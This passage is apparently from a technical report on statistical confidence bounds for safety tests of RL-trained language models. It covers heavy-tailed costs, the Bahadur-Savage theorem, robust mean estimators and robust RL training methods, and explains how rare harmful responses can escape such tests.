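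They describe the t-test as overly conservative on such data, but t-based upper bounds from the same distribution would err more often than δ allows. Hall's expansion, with its next term included, gives these approximate error rates for a nominal 5%:

| Sample size | t-based lower bound | t-based upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| 200 | 4.0% | 6.2% |
| 2,000 | 4.7% | 5.4% |

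The simulation also doesn't show how far below the mean the safe bound falls in exchange for never failing. With 20 samples and the best possible truncation threshold, it would average about 16, while a t-based lower bound would average about 73. Both are valid lower bounds on a mean of 100 in this setting, but the safe bound would rarely be high enough to justify approving anything.

The bootstrap's good result may not carry over to upper bounds either. Thomas and colleagues used the bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) version. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (Owen, 2025) reports that BCa intervals from small samples very often have coverage far below the nominal level. That paper evaluates two-sided intervals on a range of distributions with at most 20 samples, whereas the gamma simulation tested only the lower bound, which skewness makes safer.

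In the rare-cost example, the bootstrap has the same 45% error rate as the t-test, because resampling from 4,000 copies of −1 can only produce more copies of −1.

### How quickly the central limit theorem helps

The central limit theorem, which Chittepu and colleagues use to defend their normality assumption, doesn't say how large n must be. The Berry-Esseen inequality does. For every x,

|Pr(√n · (C̄ − μ)/σ ≤ x) − Φ(x)| ≤ K · β/√n, where β = E|C − μ|³/σ³

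Here μ is the true mean, C is a single cost, Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and K is a constant. Shevtsova (2011), in *On the absolute constants in the Berry-Esseen type inequalities*, proved that K can be 0.4748 for every distribution with a finite third moment. He and Cheng (2026), in *The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True*, use 0.4690. They also cite Schulz's proof that 0.4097, the smallest possible value, is enough at every sample size when the variable takes only two values, as the cost in the example does.

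In the example β is about 71, so with 4,000 observations the inequality guarantees only that the error is at most 46 percentage points. The actual error is about 26 points, because the sample mean takes its lowest possible value 45% of the time, while the normal approximation gives 19%. Reducing the bound to 1 point would take 8.4 million observations. These figures somewhat understate the problem for the t-test, because the inequality divides by the true σ, while the t-test divides by s, which is 0 in nearly half of samples of 4,000.

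The Berry-Esseen bound covers the worst case, and rules of thumb from simulations require fewer samples. Owen's paper on bootstrap intervals lists several. One common rule is that 30 samples are enough. Under a rule by Boos and Hughes-Oliver, keeping the coverage of a 95% interval at or above 94% takes (5.66γ)² samples, where γ is the skewness. For one set of highly skewed data from online commerce, that rule required 114,000 samples.

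For the rare-cost example, the rule for two-sided intervals requires about 160,000 samples. This number is lower because errors at the two ends offset each other. The one-sided formula requires about 785,000 samples to bring the upper bound's error rate within one percentage point of 10%. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* applies a similar one-sided standard to the exponential distribution, which is not even formally heavy-tailed, and finds that a t-interval needs about 5,000 samples.

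Müller measured how often a two-sided 5% t-test rejects the true mean, with 20,000 trials for each entry:

| Distribution | 50 samples | 100 samples | 500 samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 5.0% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom (symmetric) | 4.7% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| Log-normal | 10.0% | 8.2% | 5.9% |
| Pareto, α = 2.5 | 13.6% | 11.5% | 7.9% |
| 95% narrow normal, 5% log-normal | 18.8% | 15.4% | 9.6% |

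The last distribution most resembles a safety test, since most of its values are unremarkable and a few come from a wide, skewed distribution. A bootstrapped t-test did only slightly better on it, with error rates of 17.6%, 13.4% and 7.7%. Müller also proves that for Pareto-like tails with a finite variance but no third moment, the t-test's error shrinks no faster with the bootstrap than without it as the sample grows.

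Müller's own test fits an extreme-value model to the eight largest and eight smallest observations and a normal distribution to the average of the rest. Its error rates on the same mixture were 12.2%, 7.9% and 3.2%, a clear improvement. However, the test assumes that the tail roughly follows a power law, and it can fit only the tail values in the sample.

The central limit defence holds up well for ordinary reward scores. If costs were as skewed in the harmful direction as the Nemotron scores that Aouad and colleagues measured, a test with 4,000 samples and δ = 0.1 would have an error rate of at most about 10.2%, which is close enough to the 10% target for any safety test.

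A lab also has to estimate the skewness from a sample, and the sample skewness of n values can't exceed about √n, whatever the distribution. For 4,000 values the limit is about 63, which is below the true skewness of 71 in the rare-cost example. If the sample contains no high-cost response, it shows no skewness. A moderate sample skewness is therefore reassuring about the part of the distribution the sample covers, but it gives little information about responses rarer than about one in n.

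### What happens when the variance is infinite

The central limit theorem doesn't justify a t-interval when the variance is infinite. The t-statistic then doesn't approach a normal distribution, so a larger sample may not bring the interval's coverage to its nominal level. Peng (2004), in *Empirical-likelihood-based confidence interval for the mean with a heavy-tailed distribution*, drew 500 samples of 1,000 values from Fréchet distributions, which have power-law upper tails with index α, and computed normal-approximation intervals from them. At that sample size, these are nearly identical to t-intervals.

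| Tail index α | Variance | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | infinite | 78% |
| 1.8 | infinite | 87% |
| 2.0 | infinite | 90% |
| 2.2 | finite | 92% |
| 3.0 | finite | 93% |
| 5.0 | finite | 95% |

At a fixed sample size, an interval for a skewed distribution with barely finite variance is almost as unreliable as one for a distribution with infinite variance. Reliability therefore changes gradually around α = 2, where the variance becomes finite.

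Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky's result implies that, for a capped power law, coverage would be close to the values in the upper rows until the sample is large enough to include draws at the cap.

### Why no bound can do without outside knowledge

Both failures have the same cause, which Bahadur and Savage identified in 1956. According to Owen's bootstrap paper, they proved that if the set of possible distributions is broad enough, any procedure that covers the true mean with probability 1 − δ must also cover every other number with at least that probability, so the procedure is valid but useless. Müller points out that this remains true even if every moment of the distribution exists, so proving that the variance is finite doesn't help without a limit on its size.

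The reason is the same as in the rare-cost example. Suppose a policy always costs −1, and we change it so that one response in a million costs 10 million. The expected cost rises to about +9, but 99.6% of samples of 4,000 responses still contain only costs of −1. A test that passes the first policy will therefore almost always pass the second. To rule out the second policy, a test needs information that the sample doesn't contain, such as a cap on the cost, a limit on the variance, or an assumption about how quickly the tail falls.

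## What do robust mean estimators guarantee, and what must be known in advance?

A robust mean estimator is one that a few extreme values can't move far. If an upper limit on the variance is known, the best robust estimators produce confidence intervals nearly as narrow as those for normal data, whatever the shape of the distribution. But the limit has to come from outside the sample, so robust estimators don't solve the problem in the rare-cost example, where the cost that makes the policy unsafe doesn't appear at all in 45% of samples.

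Robust mean estimators fix a weakness of the sample mean. If the variance σ² is finite, Chebyshev's inequality implies that the sample mean of n values lies within σ/√(δn) of the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. Catoni (2010), in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*, proves that this is close to the best possible guarantee for the sample mean. In the worst case, one extreme value appears in only a fraction δ of samples, so its probability per draw is about δ/n. A variance of σ² allows such a value to be as large as σ√(n/δ), and a single appearance then moves the sample mean by σ/√(δn).

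### Three ways to limit an extreme value

The simplest method is the truncated mean, which replaces very large values with 0 before averaging. Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, analyse it for algorithms that choose repeatedly between options with uncertain rewards. Suppose E[X²] is at most a known number u, and the threshold is

B = √(u · n / ln(1/δ))

Removing values outside the range −B to B biases the mean by at most u/B, which equals √(u · ln(1/δ)/n). Because the remaining values are bounded, Bernstein's inequality keeps their average within a similar distance of its expectation. Bubeck and colleagues use a threshold that rises to B through the sample. With this threshold, the truncated mean exceeds the true mean by more than 4√(u · ln(1/δ)/n) with probability at most δ, and the probability that it falls below the true mean by more than this amount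 is also at most δ.

This method's error bound changes when the same constant is added to every score. If scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, adding 10 to each makes the bound about ten times larger. Bradley-Terry training leaves that constant arbitrary, so a lab would first have to subtract a rough estimate of the mean, taken from other data.

Median of means doesn't have this problem. One splits the n values into k blocks of m = n/k values, averages each block, and takes the median of the k averages. The proof in the survey by Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, is short. By Chebyshev's inequality, each block average is within 2σ/√m of the true mean with probability at least 3/4. The median can be further away than that only if at least half of the block averages are. The expected share of such blocks is at most a quarter,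 and by Hoeffding's inequality the probability that it reaches a half is at most exp(−k/8). Setting k to 8 · ln(1/δ), rounded up, makes this probability at most δ. The error is then at most

2σ√(k/n) ≈ σ√(32 · ln(1/δ)/n)

Catoni's estimator starts from the fact that the sample mean is the number θ for which the deviations Xᵢ − θ sum to 0. It compresses the deviations first and solves

Σ ψ(α(Xᵢ − θ)) = 0, where ψ(x) = ln(1 + x + x²/2) for x ≥ 0 and ψ(−x) = −ψ(x)

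For small x, ψ(x) is close to x, so ordinary values count almost in full, while a huge value counts only through its logarithm. The scale α is roughly √(2 · ln(2/δ)/(nσ²)), so one needs σ, or an upper limit on it, to compute the estimate. The usual proofs fail for heavy tails because the average of exp(tX) is infinite. Here exp(ψ(x)) is at most 1 + x + x²/2, and the average of that expression depends only on the mean and variance. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

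σ√(2 · ln(2/δ) / (n − 2 · ln(2/δ)))

Catoni's method estimates the mean, which Catoni contrasts with classical robust statistics, where the target may be another measure of the centre, such as the median of a skewed distribution. The method also reduces the influence of far fewer values than classical methods do.

### The gain at high confidence

The margins of the robust estimators grow with √ln(1/δ), while Chebyshev's margin grows with √(1/δ). The table gives the two-sided margin for a large sample as a multiple of σ/√n. The truncated-mean margins are for a true mean of 0, and the last column gives the exact margin for normal data with a known variance.

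| δ | Sample mean, Chebyshev | Truncated mean | Median of means | Catoni | Sample mean, normal data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 6.9 | 8.7 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 9.2 | 12.2 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| 0.001 | 32 | 11.0 | 15.0 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000 | 15.2 | 21.1 | 5.4 | 4.9 |

At δ = 0.1, the level in the HC-RLHF experiments, median of means guarantees a wider margin than Chebyshev's inequality does for the ordinary sample mean. Its margin is smaller only when δ is below about 0.006. Part of the difference arises because the proof uses a loose bound. With the 19 blocks that δ = 0.1 requires, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of failure to 9.3%, whereas the exact binomial calculation gives 0.9%. Median of means is also less precise than the sample mean on well-behaved data. Lugosi and Mendelson cite a result by Minsker and Strawn that, with a finite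 third moment and a suitable number of blocks, the estimator's errors approach a normal distribution with variance πσ²/(2n), which makes intervals about 25% wider than the sample mean's.

Catoni's estimator gives a better guarantee than Chebyshev's inequality at every level in the table. No method could do much better, because Catoni also proves that no estimator can beat the last column for every normal distribution with a given variance. Very small values of δ matter when a lab tests many candidates and must divide its total error probability among them.

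The user must also choose δ before computing the estimate. Median of means uses 19 blocks at δ = 0.1 and 56 at δ = 0.001, so the same data give two different estimates. Devroye, Lerasle and colleagues (2015), in *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators*, prove that no single estimator achieves this kind of margin at many values of δ for all distributions with finite variance. Such an estimator does exist if the variance is known to within a constant factor.

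### The slower rate when the variance is infinite

Robust estimators can still work if the variance is infinite but a moment of order 1 + ε is finite, for some ε between 0 and 1. Let M = E|X − μ|^(1+ε), where μ is the true mean. Up to a constant, the error of median of means is then at most

M^(1/(1+ε)) · (ln(1/δ)/n)^(ε/(1+ε))

Setting ε = 1 recovers the finite-variance case, where halving the margin takes four times as much data. With ε = 0.5, the margin shrinks like n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data. With ε = 0.2, halving it takes 64 times as much. For the Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, ε has to be slightly less than 0.5.

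Devroye and colleagues prove that no estimator has a faster rate over all distributions with a given M. The sample mean's margin shrinks at the same rate in n, so robust estimation improves only the dependence on δ. Catoni's original estimator requires a finite variance, but *A generalized Catoni's M-estimator under finite α-th moment assumption* (2020) extends the approach to distributions with infinite variance.

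### From an error bound to a usable interval

All these error bounds contain σ, u or M, which are properties of the unknown distribution. Turning an estimate into an interval that a safety test can use requires a numerical value for whichever of these appears in the bound.

Some robust mean estimators can be computed without a bound on the variance, but a confidence interval around the estimate requires one. Median of means uses only n and δ. Lee and Valiant (2020), in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in ℝ*, match Catoni's margin for large samples without knowing the variance. Their theorem guarantees that the estimate is probably within about σ√(2 · ln(1/δ)/n) of the mean, but someone who doesn't know σ can't tell how close that is. Catoni notes that if the variance is known only to be finite, an estimator can adapt to it, but no observable confidence interval is possible. Bubeck and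 colleagues write that median of means requires no knowledge of a moment bound, which is true of the estimate but not of the upper confidence bound that their algorithm computes from it, because that formula contains the moment bound.

A known range for the scores provides a limit on the variance, since values between a and b have a standard deviation of at most (b − a)/2. But putting this into Catoni's one-sided margin, σ√(2 · ln(1/δ)/n), gives

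(b − a) · √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

which is exactly Hoeffding's margin. Catoni's estimator therefore improves on Hoeffding's inequality only if the lab knows something about the variance beyond what the range implies. The variance of the old policy's scores isn't a safe substitute, because training can lengthen the tail.

Catoni also constructs an interval from a known upper bound on the kurtosis κ, by robustly estimating the variance and then the mean. Adding a constant to every score or rescaling them all doesn't change the kurtosis, so a bound on it would carry over between reward models more easily than a bound on the variance. In the rare-cost example, however, κ is about 5,000. Meeting a simple sufficient condition in Catoni's paper would then take about 560,000 samples just to estimate the variance with a 5% chance of error on each side. *Can we have it all?* (2025) also relies on moment restrictions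 to build intervals that are valid at every sample size and exact as the sample size grows to infinity.

### The Bahadur-Savage theorem

The Bahadur-Savage theorem shows why every usable interval needs such an assumption. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the theorem for data that can take arbitrarily large positive and negative values. If an interval covers the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ for every distribution with a finite mean, it also covers every other number with at least that probability.

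The proof changes the distribution in a way that the sample is unlikely to reveal. Take any distribution F with mean μ, any number y, and a small probability π. Define a new distribution that draws from F with probability 1 − π and otherwise returns the fixed value

μ + (y − μ)/π

Its mean is y, so the interval must contain y with probability at least 1 − δ when the data come from it. But a sample of n values from it differs from a sample from F with probability at most nπ, so the interval must contain y with probability at least 1 − δ − nπ when the data come from F. Since π can be as small as we like, that probability is at least 1 − δ.

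The same argument applies to tests. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) states that without a known moment bound, the power of every test is at most its error rate. A safety test with error rate δ = 0.1 and no limit on costs would therefore pass even a perfectly safe policy at most 10% of the time.

A limit on the variance breaks the argument. The altered distribution has a variance of at least about (y − μ)²/π, which grows without bound as π shrinks. If the variance can't exceed v, then π has to be at least about (y − μ)²/v, and for a large enough gap between y and μ the sample will probably contain the inserted value. The gap that can still go unnoticed with probability δ is about

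√(v · ln(1/δ)/n)

In the rare-cost example, suppose the standard deviation is known to be 141, there are 4,000 samples, and δ = 0.1. If every sampled cost is −1, no valid upper bound on the mean can be below about 2.4, which is 3.4 above the sample mean. Catoni's one-sided bound is 3.8, which is reasonably close to the best that a variance limit allows.

### One response in 5,000, again

The table applies the estimators to that example, where the true mean cost is about +1 and the threshold is 0. The calculations use the correct standard deviation of 141 (and a matching second moment for the truncated mean). The margins are one-sided except for median of means. The last column gives the sample size each method would need to pass the harmless policy that always costs −1, if the assumed standard deviation were still 141.

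| Method | Estimate if the expensive response is missing | Estimate if it appears once | Margin | Samples needed to pass the harmless policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sample mean, Chebyshev | −1 | 1.5 | 6.7 | 180,000 |
| Truncated mean | −1 | −1 | 13.6 | 740,000 |
| Median of means | −1 | −1 | 19.5 | 1.5 million |
| Catoni | −1 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 92,000 |

With 4,000 samples, the bounds are valid but too loose for any method in the table to pass either policy, even when every sampled cost is −1.

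Robustness can work strongly against the user here, as the two middle rows show. The truncated mean's threshold never exceeds about 5,900, so the estimator always replaces the cost of 10,000 with 0. Median of means uses 19 blocks of 210 responses, and the median moves only if at least 10 blocks contain an expensive response. This has a probability of about one in a billion, so the estimate is almost always −1. Catoni's estimator shrinks the cost less, counting a single cost of 10,000 as about 7,700.

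If the variance is estimated from the same sample, the median of means fails in the same way as the t-test. Whenever the high-loss response is missing from the sample, the estimated variance is 0, so the margin around the median of means is also 0 and the unsafe policy passes.

Assuming too low a limit on the variance is worse. Suppose the lab believes the standard deviation is at most 5, perhaps because an earlier policy's costs had that spread. The margin for median of means falls to 0.7, and the unsafe policy passes in practically every sample. Catoni's method now compresses large values much more strongly and counts a cost of 10,000 as about 1,100. Under this method, the policy passes unless the sample contains at least three high-cost responses, so it passes about 95% of the time. The t-test, by contrast, fails the policy whenever the sample contains even one high-cost response.

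*Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to avoid specifying a moment bound. The method computes an estimate from each block and uses a low quantile of these estimates as a lower confidence bound on a policy's value, provided that each estimate is unbiased. For costs, a high quantile serves as the upper bound. In the rare-cost example, the block averages are unbiased, but the 90% quantile of 19 block averages stays at −1 unless at least two blocks contain a high-cost response, so the unsafe policy passes about 82% of the time. Unbiasedness is not enough to make the bound reliable, because an unbiased estimate can still be far too low in most repetitions.

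Ignoring extreme values makes more sense when they are errors. Lugosi and Mendelson describe a trimmed mean that uses half of the data to set upper and lower limits and averages the other half within those limits. One version tolerates deliberate corruption of some of the data. This could help with spoiled records or faulty scores, but a test for rare harm has to count the extreme values because they are the harmful cases.

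### Capping returns and capping costs

The truncated empirical Bernstein bound in the 2015 policy improvement method needs no limit on the upper tail, but it works only as a lower bound. It comes from off-policy evaluation, which uses data from old policies to estimate how a new one would perform. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) proves the bound for nonnegative returns.

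Their experiment on Mountain Car, with 100,000 trajectories, shows how much this helps. The largest possible reweighted return was over a billion, but the largest in the sample was about 316 and the average was 0.191. The 95% lower bounds were:

| Bound | Lower bound on a return between 0 and 1 |
| --- | --- |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein, no cap | −129,703 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
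| Empirical Bernstein with a cap | 0.154 |

Anderson's bound uses the whole sorted sample and depends on the largest observed value instead of the largest possible one. A cap of around 100 worked best and changes only the few largest values.

Non-negativity is sufficient for a lower confidence bound because whatever the sample has missed can only raise the mean. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) likewise assumes only that the values are non-negative and allows an infinite variance. However, Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, applies the Bahadur-Savage argument to non-negative variables and concludes that their mean has no nontrivial upper confidence bound without further restrictions.

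In the rare-cost example, capping every cost at 100 lowers the mean from about +1 to −0.98. With an empirical Bernstein bound on the capped costs, the policy then passes unless the sample of 4,000 responses contains at least 22 expensive ones, although the expected number is 0.8. The bound is correct for the capped costs, but the policy's actual mean cost is above zero.

Repairing the bound requires adding an upper limit on the average amount the cap removes, E[max(X − c, 0)], where X is the cost and c is the cap. This amount is at most u/(4c) if E[X²] is at most u, so the repair requires the same kind of moment bound as the robust estimators. When the expensive response is missing, the best cap is about 1,700 and the total margin is 5.9, between Catoni's and Chebyshev's.

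Showing that the new policy is better than the old one requires a lower bound on the new policy's return and an upper bound on the old policy's. Capping large returns can help with only the lower bound. If the returns have a long lower tail instead, as several reward models' scores do, cutting off that tail invalidates a lower bound for the same reason that capping costs invalidates an upper bound.

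### Soft caps and self-normalised weights

The log-sum-exponential estimator replaces the hard cap with a smooth one. For non-negative values and a chosen λ > 0, it is

−(1/λ) · ln( (1/n) · Σ exp(−λXᵢ) )

Small values contribute almost linearly to the estimate. If the other values are near 0, one very large value can add only about 1/(λn), so 1/λ acts as the cap. The estimator tends to underestimate the mean, because −(1/λ) · ln E[exp(−λX)] is never above the true mean. Each term exp(−λXᵢ) lies between 0 and 1, so adding Hoeffding's margin √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the average of these terms before taking the logarithm gives a valid lower bound on the mean with no moment assumption. An upper bound is no easier to get than with a hard cap.

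Self-normalised estimators address large likelihood ratios. They divide the weighted sum of scores by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

Σ ρᵢrᵢ / Σ ρᵢ

The result always lies between the lowest and highest scores in the sample, so it can't become far larger than any of them, as the ordinary reweighted average can. It can still be inaccurate. With a single response, the ratio cancels and the estimate is that response's score, which on average measures the old policy. With more responses, the estimate moves towards the new policy's expected score only as the sample includes the responses with large ratios. When those are missing, the estimate can look precise but mostly reflect the scores of responses the old policy tends to write.

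## Do robust estimators improve training, and do they certify anything?

Robust statistics often improve training, especially when the outliers are noise or when each prompt gets only a few responses. None of the methods below certifies that a new language model is better than the old one. Most of their theorems bound the error in estimating a gradient or an advantage. Two concern a policy's performance, but they depend on quantities nobody knows for a language model.

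### Earlier work on control tasks

After measuring heavy-tailed gradients in PPO, Garg and colleagues tried replacing its clipping with a robust estimator. They removed the clip on the likelihood ratio, a similar clip on the critic's loss, and the cap on the length of the gradient. Instead, they split each batch into blocks, averaged the gradients within each block, and took the geometric median of the block averages, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them. This method extends the median of means from numbers to vectors.

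On seven of the eight simulated control tasks, the new method clearly beat PPO without its safeguards and came close to ordinary PPO, but did not improve on it. The result is better evidence for the paper's explanation of why clipping works than for replacing clipping. The geometric median is still used to estimate the mean gradient. When gradients are skewed, the estimate is biased towards typical gradients, and this bias shrinks as the blocks grow.

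In a separate experiment, capping large negative advantages improved results on five of the eight tasks. The cap was tuned for each task, so the gain somewhat overstates the benefit. These outliers had been traced to a critic that overestimated some actions, so the cap probably removed more error than information.

Zhu and colleagues applied the median of means to offline learning, where an algorithm learns only from recorded data. Their evaluation method, ROAM, splits the data into K parts and uses each part to estimate the future reward of every action in every situation. It then takes the median of the K estimates. ROOM does the same while learning a policy, and a cautious version replaces the median with a lower quantile. ROAM's root-mean-square error was 1.5 to 30 times smaller than that of the non-robust methods. On several standard robot datasets, ROOM's scores were about 1.3 to 3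 times those of the algorithm it was built on. Averaging the K estimates instead of taking their median gave no such benefit, so the gain didn't come just from combining several estimates.

These experiments suited the method unusually well. The researchers made the rewards heavy-tailed by adding noise from a symmetric t-distribution with mean zero. The noise didn't depend on the action, so an extreme reward contained no information about which policy was better, and ignoring it could only help. Because the noise was symmetric, ignoring large values on both sides also caused little bias. With skewed rewards, the median of K estimates can be systematically too high or too low.

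*Provably Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2023) presents a third method, which makes the bias vanish over time. Temporal-difference learning trains a function to predict future reward by comparing each prediction with the next reward plus the next prediction. The robust version discards any gradient longer than a threshold b, which grows during training. If the rewards have a finite moment of order 1 + p, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/b^p.

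The simulations used Pareto noise with tail indices of 1.2 and 1.4, which has infinite variance. Ordinary temporal-difference learning often made very large errors, while the robust version converged. But the bias from discarding large noise values can take a very long time to disappear. For a tail index of 1.2, values above a threshold b contribute about 6/b^0.2 to the mean. Discarding them lowers the mean reward by about 0.95 at a threshold of 10,000 and by about 0.38 at a threshold of one million. These errors are substantial because the theory assumes expected rewards between −1 and 1.

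### A median baseline for small groups

GRPO's mean baseline is unreliable when the group is small. One unusually high score can raise the mean above a fairly good response's score and make that response's advantage negative. *MC-GRPO* (Kim, 2026) calls this a sign flip and measures how often it happens by comparing small groups with a reference set of 128 responses to the same prompt. Flips were most common in groups of two and four, and a median baseline reduced them. Reversing the signs of some advantages during training lowered final accuracy, which supports the view that flips hurt learning.

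MC-GRPO samples one extra response, uses the median score as the baseline, and divides by the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance from that baseline. The response at the median has an advantage of 0 and drops out of the update. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The middle column is a control that also samples an extra response but keeps the mean baseline.

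| Responses used per prompt | GRPO | GRPO with an extra response | MC-GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 78.9% | 79.7% | 83.5% |
| 4 | 81.3% | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| 8 | 84.5% | 83.3% | 84.6% |

The gain is large with two responses and nearly disappears with eight. The extra response alone doesn't seem to explain the gain, although the control for two responses may be slightly unfair because it used three sampled responses, while Kim's main results list four for the 83.5% figure. Kim found similar gains for small groups with four other combinations of model and dataset.

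The rewards came from automatic checkers, so there were no enormous scores of the kind that make a median useful. With right-or-wrong rewards, the expected update for a single prompt still points towards a higher success rate, at least before clipping. The median baseline and the MAD change only how much weight each prompt gets.

However, when rewards take only two values, more than half of the responses in an odd-sized group share the same reward, so that reward is the median and the MAD is 0. The advantage's denominator is then just the small constant that prevents division by zero. If a correct answer earns 2 points and the constant is 0.0001, a lone wrong answer gets an advantage of −20,000. The optimiser rescales gradients, which limits the damage. But when rewards take more than two values, some groups have a MAD of 0 and others don't, and those with a MAD of 0 could dominate a batch.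 Kim notes that it is unclear whether the benefits would carry over to noisier learned reward models.

### Why a robust centre is not enough

An outlier can erase the contrast among the other responses in a group. Li and colleagues prove in their paper on a dual-channel method that a robust baseline alone cannot fix this. If one reward grows by Δ while the baseline stays bounded, the outlier's distance from the baseline grows in proportion to Δ. Every distance is then divided by a common scale. If that scale stays bounded, the outlier's advantage grows without limit. If the scale grows quickly enough to keep that advantage bounded, it shrinks all the other advantages towards 0.

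The table shows both outcomes for five responses that score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100. The last three methods use the median as the baseline.

| Method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | −0.54 | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.46 | 2.00 |
| Median, divided by the root-mean-square distance | −0.05 | −0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 2.24 |
| Median, divided by the MAD | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 97 |
| Median, with distances compressed first | −1.20 | −0.94 | 0 | 0.94 | 1.34 |

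The last row uses the function that Li and colleagues apply to each distance u before computing the scale:

χ(u) = u / √(1 + (u/κ)²)

The compressed value never exceeds κ in size and is close to u when u is small. In the paper's stress test, adding compression to a robust baseline raised the preserved contrast from 3.5% to 52%. That baseline is a more elaborate robust estimator than the median.

With κ = 1, the setting in that test, compression biases extreme scores far more than ordinary ones. A typical score in those groups was about 0.165 from the centre, and compression reduces this distance by about 1%. It reduces a distance of 18.6, the size of the largest artificial outlier, by 95%. Training then penalises a response 2,000 points below the baseline hardly more than one 20 points below it.

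Li and colleagues also prove that the expected gradient for each prompt keeps its direction if the baseline and scale for each response use only the other responses in its group. This holds whether the baseline is a mean or a median, and only the weight of each prompt changes. Compressing the distance itself breaks this result, because the policy then learns from a different reward.

The second channel replaces the ordinary average of each response's token log-ratios in group sequence policy optimisation with a similar robust average. When the researchers disturbed a contiguous fifth of a response's tokens, the robust average reduced the resulting change in the response's log-weight by about 87%. Both averages give a surrogate for the likelihood ratio rather than an exact correction.

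With a learned reward model, the full method raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on five mathematics benchmarks by 4.0 points, and that of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct by 2.0 points. When the reward came from a program that checked the answers, the gains were 2.1 and 1.3 points. A checker cannot produce an extreme reward, so these gains must have another cause. On Qwen with the learned reward, the reward channel alone added 1.0 point and the ratio channel alone added 2.2.

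### Truncating ratios according to confidence

Likelihood ratios can also need correcting when the inference and training engines disagree about a token's probability. Yu and colleagues cap that ratio at

1 + λ(1 − p)

where p is the training engine's probability for the token and λ is 2.3 by default. The cap is 3.07 for a token with probability 0.1, 2.15 for one with probability 0.5, and 1.02 for one with probability 0.99. It reflects the earlier finding that the same disagreement between engines moves the ratio much further for an unlikely token. (A small floor on 1 − p stops the method from truncating mere rounding error.)

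The experiments used three mixture-of-experts models, trained on GSM8K and tested on five mathematics benchmarks, with three runs for each method. Average accuracy rose from 31.0% without correction to 34.8% with the cap on the first model, from 35.8% to 37.2% on the second, and from 68.3% to 69.9% on the third. The best competing method scored 0.4 to 0.7 points lower on each model, about the size of the variation between runs. Correcting the mismatch clearly helped the first model, but the advantage of this cap over competing methods is less certain.

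A badly placed limit can be far worse than none. The first model started at 28.9% and fell to 8.9% with a fixed cap of 1.13, although this cap truncated about as many tokens as the new method. Raising unusually small ratios as well as capping large ones left it at 6.0%. The number of values a method truncates is therefore a poor guide to its effect.

The theorem behind the method bounds the mean squared error of the gradient by

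B² · (E[k − f])² + (B²/n) · E[f²]

where k is the exact ratio, f is the truncated one, n is the number of tokens, and B is the greatest length of a single token's gradient before weighting. The second term shrinks with more data, but the first doesn't. With a fixed λ, an enormous batch would give a very precise estimate of a slightly wrong gradient. In a measurement on the untrained model, the length of this bias was 0.0064, compared with 0.0078 for a fixed cap of 2. And because these ratios apply to single tokens, even zero bias here would not mean an unbiased estimate of the new policy's expected reward.

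### Is an outlier an error or a signal?

Clipping can reverse which of two policies has the higher mean. Suppose the old policy always writes a response that scores 0. The new policy has two possible responses. It writes one that scores 1 in 99% of cases and one that scores −200 in the other 1%. Its mean score is

0.99 · 1 + 0.01 · (−200) = −1.01

so by this measure it is worse than the old policy. If every score is first clipped to lie between −10 and 10, its mean becomes 0.89 and it looks better. Any lower limit above −99 would reverse the order. The same thing can happen in the other direction, where clipping rejects a policy whose rare response is extremely good.

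Whether this reversal is a mistake depends on why the response scored −200.

| Reason for the score of −200 | New policy's mean score | Mean after clipping | Mean true utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The reward model made an error, and people would value the response at 1 | −1.01 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| The response does serious harm, and −200 is its correct value | −1.01 | 0.89 | −1.01 |

Clipping gives the right answer in the first case but not the second. The scores are identical in both, so no estimator that uses only the scores can distinguish the two cases.

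Extreme scores are suspect because comparisons barely constrain the far tail of a reward model, and strong optimisation searches for responses that the model overrates. Ignoring such scores is sensible when they are errors, as in the experiment by Kwa and colleagues that rewarded the word "the". But safety measures are often meant to detect rare and very bad outcomes, and a method that reduces the influence of extreme scores also makes training less sensitive to those outcomes.

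The experiments above mostly cover the first case. Zhu and colleagues, Cayci and Eryilmaz, and the dual-channel stress test all added the extreme rewards artificially, and the benchmarks for language models measured mathematics, summarisation and tool use. None of the language-model tests included a rare response whose true value was extreme. They therefore provide little evidence about whether robust training would make a model more likely to do rare, serious harm.

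A correctly computed likelihood ratio is the right weight for its response or token, however large it is, so a large ratio is not evidence of a mistake. Truncating it introduces bias to reduce variance.

A lab can resolve the ambiguity in rewards by collecting evidence from outside the scores. In the example, 10,000 responses would contain about 100 that score −200, few enough for people to read them all. The lab could then correct the errors and keep the real harms in the average. This review would miss harmful responses that the reward model gave ordinary scores. Li and colleagues likewise warn that robust aggregation doesn't guarantee a valid reward model, and they recommend independent audits of the rewards.

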